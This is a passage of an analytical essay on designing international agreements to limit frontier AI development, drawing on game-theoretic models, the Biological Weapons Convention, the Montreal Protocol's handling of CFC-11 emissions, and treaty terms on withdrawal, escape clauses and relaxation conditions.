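Reciprocity works only if the victim of a breach can retaliate. Fearon notes that tit-for-tat may not work between factions sharing power after a civil war, because whichever faction gains control of the state can eliminate or permanently weaken the others. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be able to do the same to its rival.

To include this in the repeated game, let k be the chance that a breach succeeds completely, so that the cheat gets T in every later period as well. The condition for compliance becomes

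δ × (1 − k) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, k can be as high as 60 percent before the agreement fails. If success is certain, no discount factor is high enough to sustain the agreement. Patience can make the agreement harder to sustain, because a state that cares more about the distant future also values permanent dominance more.

The objection is therefore strong only where one breach could settle the contest. If a yearly discount factor of 0.8 were the only constraint, Gan's two states could deter a breach even if they took about five years to discover it, but his response window is 12 months at most. If monitoring detects a breach within that window, states again have a later round in which to punish the cheat. An agreement can also divide its obligations into steps small enough that breaking any one of them would not give a decisive lead. Dung and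 Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would let one state dominate the rest, and if they are right, a lead would not be decisive.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine rivals who can always respond to a breach but may be behind when they do. The two economists wrote after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier". They asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

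In the model, each of two companies chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap between capability and safety knowledge widens. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but they rise if both advance equally.

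The outcome depends on the risk of racing, which the paper expresses as a single average rate. In one of its examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as much as its rival's does. The results then fall into three ranges:

| Risk rate | Equilibrium behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium; permanent pacing from a level start is not |
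| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium; unconditional racing is not |

In the lowest range, each company can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get if both held back forever, so no threat of retaliation can sustain permanent pacing. At a rate of 0.9, if the companies start level, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each and permanent racing about 0.34. But a company that expects its rival to race regardless still does better by racing. At rates above 1, a company does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

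If perceived risk fell from 0.9 to 0.4, racing would be the only outcome left. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Pacing also requires a company that starts ahead to hold back while its rival catches up. If safety knowledge is far enough behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide new models for a fixed time before deploying them. A company that secretly races during this delay keeps its lead even after its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and the limit depends on the risk. Putting constant risk rates into their formula, with the other values from the same example, shows that lowering the rate from 0.9 to 0.7 shortens the longest tolerable delay by about two-thirds. Less worried companies must therefore be more open with each other to sustain pacing. The paper suggests that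 outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce the delay.

The model is purely theoretical and leaves out much that matters to states. It assumes a disaster costs the companies only their profits, so governments that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier. However, it excludes the case where reciprocity is weakest, in which a lead allows one company to disable the other. It also assumes the companies know the true risk, which governments do not.

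### Tying AI commitments to trade

States can give each other more to lose from breaching an AI agreement by linking it to something else they value. Trade is an obvious candidate because it continues to bring benefits in calm periods, when the benefits of an AI agreement seem small.

Suppose two states expect an AI crisis in only 2 percent of periods. Future AI cooperation is then worth 2.76, which is too little to deter a breach that gains 3. They also have a trade agreement worth 2 per period, or 8 over the future, and breaking it would gain 3 as well. If breaking either agreement ends both, a state that cheats would do best to break both at once. It would gain 6 but lose 10.76, so both agreements hold. The trade agreement is worth more than is needed to deter a breach of it, and when the two are linked, the surplus helps deter a breach of the AI agreement.

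The trade agreement may also have too little surplus to support the AI agreement. If the gain from breaking the trade agreement rose to 7.9, that agreement would just survive on its own, because its future is worth 8. Linked to the AI agreement, it would fail, because a state could gain 10.9 by breaking both and would lose only 10.76. With the agreements linked, a mistaken accusation about a training run would also end trade between the two countries.

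Linkage also gives each side more to bargain with. Fearon describes how governments, usually the American one, have threatened mutually damaging trade wars to obtain better market access. A government in a linked agreement could threaten to stop AI inspections unless its partner cut tariffs. In a quiet period, the partner might see inspections as the easiest thing to give up. A threat to cut off trade unless the partner allowed inspections could be hard to believe, because doing so would also hurt the state that made the threat, and its exporters would object to losing sales over a breach that had harmed nobody.

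Chip restrictions and a trade truce are already on the agenda between Washington and Beijing in 2026, so AI safety would be hard to keep separate from trade. Chips are a particularly awkward reward for compliance. Selling more of them to the state that is behind gives it more to lose by breaking the agreement, but also speeds up its research, which leaves the other side less time to respond if it does. Access to other goods, or to computing services that the supplier could switch off, would provide a similar incentive with less of that risk.

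## The biological weapons and ozone treaties between crises

States can respond to a treaty breach only if they find out about it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, illustrate how much this matters. Both have been through decades in which the public saw little danger. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale for more than 15 years and faced almost no consequences. When factories in China breached the Montreal Protocol, emissions returned to their earlier level the year after scientists reported it.

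### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. Its 189 parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons for delivering them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026) notes that the parties have no binding system of verification, only voluntary annual declarations. Inspection would be difficult because whether work is banned depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to develop a vaccine, so an inspector who saw the equipment would still have to judge what it was for. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

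Governments accepted a ban without inspections partly because they thought little was at stake. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because it had decided that a nuclear power did not need them. But in the early 1970s, at about the time they signed the ban, Soviet leaders set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes to develop such weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

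Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running one too. The United States had stopped its programme but could not prove it, so its compliance could not persuade the Soviet Union to comply. Americans who trusted the treaty thought both sides were complying, but the Soviet Union was cheating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, that is the best outcome for the state that cheats and the worst for the state that complies.

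In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government challenged this account in 1980 but could not send anyone to check it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The dispute was not settled until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A visible incident may do little to end a quiet period if nobody can establish its cause.

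### The failed inspection protocol

In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to facilities and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The first objection had some merit, since a small weapons laboratory would be easy to hide. But the Soviet programme had dozens of sites, and its managers would have found it harder to disguise them if foreigners could visit.

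That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. In December the American delegation nevertheless proposed ending the protocol negotiators' mandate, and the treaty's review conference broke up without agreement. The American government responded to the danger mainly by spending far more on its own defences, which did not require letting inspectors in. A lack of alarm therefore does not explain the protocol's failure, since the danger had rarely been more visible.

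The parties to the biological weapons treaty had no permanent support unit until 2006. The unit began with three staff, and a review conference in 2022 added a fourth. The body that carries out inspections for the separate ban on chemical weapons has about 500.

The 2022 conference also set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the conference, told delegates in August 2026 that it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock" and put verification back on the agenda. He warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by a longtime observer of these meetings, reports that 93.5 percent of the group's draft text was by then agreed or nearly agreed. The group had five working days left, which the United Nations' *Session Program*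 (2026) schedules for 7 to 11 December.

Inspections are further off than that percentage suggests. The passages on verification mostly settle what future discussions might cover. The main new institutions would be a body to promote international cooperation and another to review developments in science. The second would have a lot to review, since biological threats now include AI-enabled ones (Khotcholava, 2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*). The hardest remaining dispute was over exports. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

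In the meantime, a state accused of violating the convention has no agreed procedure for clearing its name, even if it has done nothing wrong. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune found that he offered no documented evidence.

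### Why countries joined the ozone treaty and stayed

Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs. But once the protocol covers a chemical, the parties can tighten the limits on it by a decision that binds them all, without new ratifications. They did so in 1990 and 1992, turning the halving into a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

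Two other features drew in reluctant countries. The parties stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to alternatives.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explained why this worked. No authority can force states to keep a treaty, so he argued that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the parties are willing to carry out any punishment they threaten. A simple version of his model shows how demanding this standard is. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all of them cut, each gains 290, but the only self-enforcing treaty has four members.

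If only three members cut, each gains 9 from the joint cuts but loses 10 by making its own, so they would rather stop. With four, each gains 12 and loses 10, for a net gain of 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting and the one that left would get nothing, so all four stay. But a fifth member could leave knowing that the other four would carry on, and it would then get 12 without cutting instead of a net 5.

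Trade restrictions change this calculation. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.2 for every member that refuses to trade with it. Joining costs it 10 and brings 3 from its own cut, so it joins once the trade losses it avoids reach 7, which takes 35 members. Countries prefer to stay out if there are fewer members than that, but once there are more, all the rest want to join. A large enough bloc therefore has to form at the start, so the negotiators agreed that the protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The threat to refuse trade was also believable, because production would otherwise have moved to outsiders and undone the members' cuts.

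Barrett cites American government estimates from the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country cut them. The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, was therefore better off complying alone than if nobody complied, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The ozone treaty is good evidence that trade rules and payments can bring in hesitant countries, but weaker evidence that the main rivals will resist a strong temptation to cheat.

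### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

The ozone treaty's most serious test involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Scientists could check this claim without entering any factories, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere and anyone with the right instruments can measure it.

Natural processes, mostly in the upper atmosphere, destroy about 1.7 percent of the world's CFC-11 each year. Between 2002 and 2012 the amount in the air fell by only 0.85 percent a year, so new emissions of about 54,000 tonnes a year must have made up the difference. Leaks from old foam and equipment could account for much of this. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. Either emissions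 had risen or the atmosphere was removing the gas more slowly.

The team also found that the gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most industry is, and the southern had grown by 50 percent. At an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn peaks in CFC-11 had begun to coincide with peaks in other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, which had not happened before 2013. The team estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13 gigagrams, to 67 gigagrams in 2014–2016, although changes in atmospheric circulation meant that the true rise might be only half as large. They thought old foam was an unlikely cause, because its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. The most likely explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

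The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China as soon as the paper appeared and found widespread illegal use in the foam industry. The following year Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, confirmed the location with readings from stations in South Korea and Japan. They traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Hebei and Shandong (Environmental Investigation Agency, *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*).

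Emissions then fell quickly. The figures below come from later estimates that account for changes in wind, so they differ slightly from the 2018 estimates.

| Period | Global emissions (gigagrams a year) | Emissions from eastern China (gigagrams a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| After the rise (2014–2018 globally, 2014–2017 in eastern China) | 69 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Exposure probably did much to stop the cheating. China announced tougher enforcement, and The Conversation (2019) reported that the authorities had closed some illegal plants. But emissions of related chemicals from the same region began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already dropping in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the first paper came out. Atmospheric measurements were also much more useful for estimating how much governments were missing than for locating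 it. Chinese inspectors found far less illegal production than the readings implied, and nobody has located the source of the remaining increase.

Detection was also slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, but the world didn't learn of it until 2018. By 2020 the violations had added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the CFC-11 stored in foam, which will leak out over decades. A five-year delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, but in Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window is a year at most.

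### Neglect in a successful treaty

The size of the ozone hole makes the news, but it is a poor guide to compliance. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds over the Antarctic, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The change was unrelated to what factories were doing, and recovery by the 2070s still looked on course.

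Smaller problems have grown where the parties paid little attention. They exempted chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other products, because they expected this use to decline and very little of the gas to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that the exempt use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 percent of the gas escapes, compared with the 0.5 percent the parties had assumed. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

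Governments are also spending less on the ozone treaty, one of the most successful ever signed. Since 2016 the parties have been phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that developing countries would need an estimated $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, and that the fund had received a record $965 million for the previous three years. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. KT Press also reports that declared emissions of one of these gases, HFC-23, do not match what scientists measure in the air.

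### What explains the difference

The ozone treaty had reliable detection, affordable substitutes, payments for poorer countries and trade penalties, and it covered goods of little military value. The weapons convention had none of these advantages. Because the treaties differ in all these ways, a simple comparison cannot show which advantage mattered most, but the details of each breach offer some evidence.

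Substitutes, payments and trade penalties were all in place when the illegal production of CFC-11 began, so they did not prevent it. But they left the Chinese government with little reason to defend it. The violators were private companies saving money on foam, and their violations gave China no power over other states, so the government had little to lose by acting when the evidence arrived.

The Soviet government itself violated the biological weapons treaty. After Sverdlovsk, the United States had real evidence and openly accused the Soviet Union, which continued its weapons program anyway. Better detection might have helped by making denial impossible, but it would not have made the weapons less attractive to the people building them.

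Low military value therefore seems to be the most important of the five differences, partly because it makes detection easier to arrange. A country gives away no secrets by letting a foreign scientist sample its air, but an inspector in a biodefence laboratory may learn many. Some verification is still possible when weapons have military value. The ban on chemical weapons has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, though Syria had kept and used weapons it had not declared.

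### Where AI fits

| | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Rarely, because small laboratories look alike | Yes, from the air, though slowly | Perhaps, through chips and data centres |
| Is there a cheap substitute? | Nuclear powers thought they had one | Yes, for most uses | Only for some civilian uses |
| Does cheating bring power over rivals? | Some states believed so | No | Many governments believe so |
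| Who would be likely to cheat? | Governments | Companies | Either |

AI shares the troublesome features of biological weapons. The same model can help design a medicine or a weapon, and a government may want the forbidden capability for itself. Inspectors might also see secrets worth stealing. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can make more, much as a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample.

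AI also resembles the ozone case in that it depends on an input only a few companies can make. Governments could therefore try a calculation similar to the one that exposed the CFC-11. If manufacturers' records show that they have sold five million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 4.75 million, then 5 percent are missing. That would be a valuable warning in a quiet period because it requires no accident or leak. However, a state that makes its own chips could falsify the records, whereas the CFC-11 calculation used measurements of the air over Hawaii, which the Chinese foam makers could not falsify.

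Improving algorithms make the comparison weaker still. A tonne of CFC-11 released in 2030 will do about as much harm as a tonne released in 2013, so a small leak stays small. Missing chips become more dangerous over time because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. Suppose training one takes 20 times as much computing power as the missing chips can supply, and the requirement halves every year. In a little over four years those chips would be enough, and an inspector counting hardware would have seen no change. Algorithms also leave no trace in the air or at customs. People can pass them on in conversation, and in that respect they are harder to control than bacteria.

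The ozone treaty's economic tools would only partly work for AI. Chemical companies could sell the same customers a different refrigerant, but a state that wants the most capable models for a strategic lead has no substitute if it gives them up. Payments and access to chips might persuade countries with no leading developer to join, as the fund and the trade rules persuaded developing countries, but they would do less to persuade the United States and China. Barrett's bloc works because an outsider faces many members at once, and neither of these two countries would face a bloc worth joining unless the other was already in it.

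The Montreal Protocol's rule for tightening limits is probably the easiest part to borrow. A cap on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improved, perhaps every year. The parties to an AI treaty could lower it as the Protocol's parties brought forward the end of CFCs, without new ratifications, which would take far too long. Ten years after governments agreed to phase down HFCs, a change each country did have to ratify, 22 of the Protocol's 198 parties had still not done so.

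## Treaty terms on duration, withdrawal and review

Besides deciding how limits can change, negotiators must settle how long a treaty lasts, how a party may leave, whether it can suspend a duty, and when all parties must meet to review the treaty. Aust warns in *Duration and termination* that negotiators often neglect these questions and should not leave them until the end of the talks.

If a treaty's terms on duration and withdrawal are too rigid, cautious states stay out, or they join and cheat once the obligations become too burdensome. But terms that are too loose let states leave as soon as the danger seems remote. Governments argued over this in the 1960s while negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* quotes an Italian delegate who compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed.

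The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restricts withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit terms. A party can leave if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms their obligations. A government that had only come to think the danger was smaller would have a weak case on this ground.

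Exit terms vary widely among the treaties that set them. Huikuri (2023) notes that members can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws.

### How common each term is

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos built a dataset of 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. The findings below come from her book *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), including its chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*.

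| Term | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Limited duration | More than half of agreements, including over 80 percent of economic ones and just over half of environmental ones |
| Withdrawal clause | 70 percent |
| Escape clause | 19 percent |
| None of these | 13 agreements, or about 6 percent |
| Monitoring | Just over half |

Koremenos explains limited duration by uncertainty about how an agreement's benefits will change or how it will work in practice. States are more likely to set an end date when they face this uncertainty, as they did in 60 percent of the sample. Her earlier study, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that end dates were also more common when states were more averse to risk, and less common when a limited term had significant drawbacks.

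By this reasoning, states would want an end date in an AI treaty, since few subjects are harder to predict. But the data only record which terms states chose. They can't show that those terms made agreements last, and they leave out failed negotiations.

### Fixed terms and renewal

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) argues that an end date can make a commitment more believable. For example, in 1962 coffee-exporting countries agreed on quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. A short agreement suited both groups because they could soon renegotiate, so each agreement only had to stay worthwhile until the next one. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

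The United States joined the coffee cartel because it feared that unstable prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War. The cartel was no longer needed once prices had steadied, those economies had diversified and the Cold War was over. Koremenos considers its end a success, like ending treatment when a broken limb has healed. Governments could observe coffee prices and the end of the Cold War, but they would have much less evidence that a hidden danger from AI had gone.

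The weakness of a fixed term is that the treaty expires on schedule even if relations between the parties are at their worst. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The two governments extended it in 2021, shortly before it would have expired. Inspections had stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations. The treaty expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have restored the inspections.

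States can also set a date for deciding whether to continue a treaty. The NPT took effect in 1970, and its parties had to choose after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further periods. The United States and the Soviet Union originally wanted no time limit. America's European allies demanded one because they feared for their security and their access to nuclear technology, and Germany would have preferred five to ten years.

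By 1995 the allies had dropped their objections, partly because American military support had reassured them. The main critics were now non-aligned states, which complained that the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. One proposal was to extend the treaty for a series of fixed periods, with a vote at the end of each. Under the "green light" version the treaty would continue only if the parties voted for it, and under the "red light" version it would continue unless they voted to end it.

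The parties chose an indefinite extension, under the slogan "permanence with accountability". Over the next 25 years, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Permanence with Accountability*, states without nuclear weapons tried and failed to get the five recognised nuclear powers to report on disarmament in more detail. They might have had more influence if another vote had been approaching. However, a treaty that needs regular votes to continue may lose one in a quiet period. This treaty no longer needs them, and it now has more than 190 member states.

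### Withdrawal with notice

A notice period gives the remaining parties time to prepare or to change the departing state's mind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Any of them could end it for all five with two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, early enough to end the treaty on that date, and walked out of talks on a replacement in January 1936. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The notice period did not keep Japan in the treaty, but it gave the other parties useful warning because battleships took years to build. Two years' notice would be less useful in AI if a rival could gain a decisive lead within a year of restarting.

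A notice period also gives domestic opponents of withdrawal time to act. In 2016 South Africa gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice before it took effect. Helfer (2019) records in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that The Gambia also revoked its notice.

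The Paris climate agreement barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal in its first three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it could not take effect until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. Joe Biden rejoined within months. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year wait was over, so the second exit took only one year. The terms delayed the first exit by 41 months but didn't secure compliance during that time, because Trump had said in 2017 that the United States would stop carrying out the agreement.

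Strict withdrawal terms do not necessarily discourage states from joining a treaty. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a working paper, argues that states are more likely to sign environmental agreements with relatively long notice periods, possibly because a state considering restraint wants assurance that others won't leave suddenly. Helfer also cites Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to require longer notice when the parties have an incentive to cheat. Parties to an AI agreement would have that incentive.

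### The "extraordinary events" clause

Many arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must usually give its reasons, but no court or council decides whether they are good enough. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the government from developing protection against terrorists and hostile states. He also thought the collapse of the Soviet Union had changed the situation the treaty was written for.

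The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had a similar clause. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The treaty had no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, the treaty ended in August, and the American military tested a previously banned type of missile 16 days later. Neither side used the notice period to resolve the dispute, though it gave both time to prepare for the treaty's end.

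North Korea exploited the notice period. It gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal.

Drafters can make the withdrawal clause stricter. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, states must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and a state at war remains bound until the conflict ends. No nuclear-armed state has joined, though the main reason is surely that it would have to disarm.

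A state that wants to gain by cheating may not use a treaty's exit clause. No party has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, although doing so requires only three months' notice. The Soviet Union stayed in while running its secret weapons programme, because leaving would have alerted the states it was deceiving.

### Escape clauses and their price

An escape clause lets a party suspend an obligation for a time without leaving the treaty, if it accepts a stated penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models governments that set trade barriers repeatedly and sometimes face unexpected political pressure at home. In the model, agreements with an escape clause last longer. Rosendorff and Milner add that such agreements are easier to reach, because states know they aren't fixing the division of gains forever.

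The cost has to be at the right level. In an example that is not from their paper, two states each gain 1 a year from an agreement. At a discount factor of 0.8, future cooperation is worth at most four times that, or 4. A state would gain 1 by breaking its obligation in an ordinary year, but 6 in the one year out of ten when it comes under heavy pressure at home. Because 6 is more than 4, the state breaks the agreement in such a year. With two states, one of them does so after about five years on average.

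Now suppose a state can suspend its obligation for a year by compensating the other, which loses 4 from the suspension. The payments cancel out over time, so the agreement is worth 1 + 0.1 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 a year, or 4.8 over the future. The agreement lasts if the compensation is set between 1 and 4.8. If it were lower, states would suspend their obligations every year, and if it were higher, a state under pressure would do better to break the agreement than to pay.

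A price that states set during an alarm can become too high in a quiet period. Suppose they set it at 4 and later lower their estimate of the yearly benefit from 1 to 0.7. Future cooperation is then worth only 3.6, so a state under pressure would break the agreement rather than pay 4, though it would still pay a price of 2.

Escape clauses suit tariffs better than AI limits. A government that raises a tariff under pressure can remove it later, but a state that suspended a limit on AI training for a year would keep any model it trained in that time. An escape clause in an AI treaty would be safer for duties whose suspension brings no lasting advantage, such as contributions to a shared budget. Suspending inspections could be as dangerous as suspending the limit itself, because a state could use the gap to hide a breakout.

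### Reviews and adjustable limits

A scheduled review makes governments return to a subject even when nothing has gone wrong, but it can become routine and change nothing. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years and decide by consensus, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document.

Reviews may be more useful if the parties can adjust the treaty's limits in response. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a detailed example for AI. The institute is an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence under current conditions. The draft agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic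 steps of a computer, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². An international technical body would test new models trained within these limits, and the results would inform decisions about whether to change the limits.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the parties would have to cut the upper limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability constant, and the limit would reach the current monitoring threshold in a little over four years. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which should slow this trend, but such research is hard to police.

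If parties can lower a limit easily, they can probably raise it easily too. Under the draft, only a few governments need to agree to a change, beginning with an executive council of the United States and China. That would help them respond quickly to a worrying test result, but it would also make it easier for them to loosen the limits together in a quiet period, under pressure from their own companies. Negotiators could reduce this risk by scheduling yearly cuts in advance and requiring a larger majority to cancel them.

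### When limits on AI should end

None of these devices gives governments a way to determine when a danger has passed. Lennart Finke looked for precedents in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which surveys eight treaty regimes: the START treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the nuclear weapons ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None set specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Most of their terms deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

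Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI, that a few weaker AI states have stayed out, and that reputation is the main reason to comply. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition and judges it by four tests, here in his order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it cheaply or opponents of AI try to block it.
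- **Sovereignty:** a state that changes its view of the risks has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** the parties can agree on whether someone has met the condition.
- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He then grades seven options. The grades are his own informal judgments.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
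| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agreeing on the conditions later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

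Progress in safety is the only option with high accuracy, but nobody knows how to define sufficient progress. A council of experts could judge it, though governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. More specific tests are possible, such as whether paid testers can make a capable model produce harmful output. Finke does not think any of the tests he discusses would be sufficient alone.

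In a quiet period, governments would most naturally choose an absence of incidents as the condition for lifting the cap. Finke acknowledges that safe use of today's models under a cap may be weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe without one, and that somebody could cause incidents deliberately to keep the cap in place. His medium grade for the condition's accuracy therefore seems generous, particularly since the cap itself may be preventing incidents.

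He recommends combining several of the options. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

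Finke chose a four-month notice period by imagining a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at that point could restart in time to stay ahead. The period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Koremenos published with Allison Nau in 2010. But a short notice period gives the remaining parties less warning. If the departing state had quietly prepared for a year before giving notice, the others would have four months to catch up.

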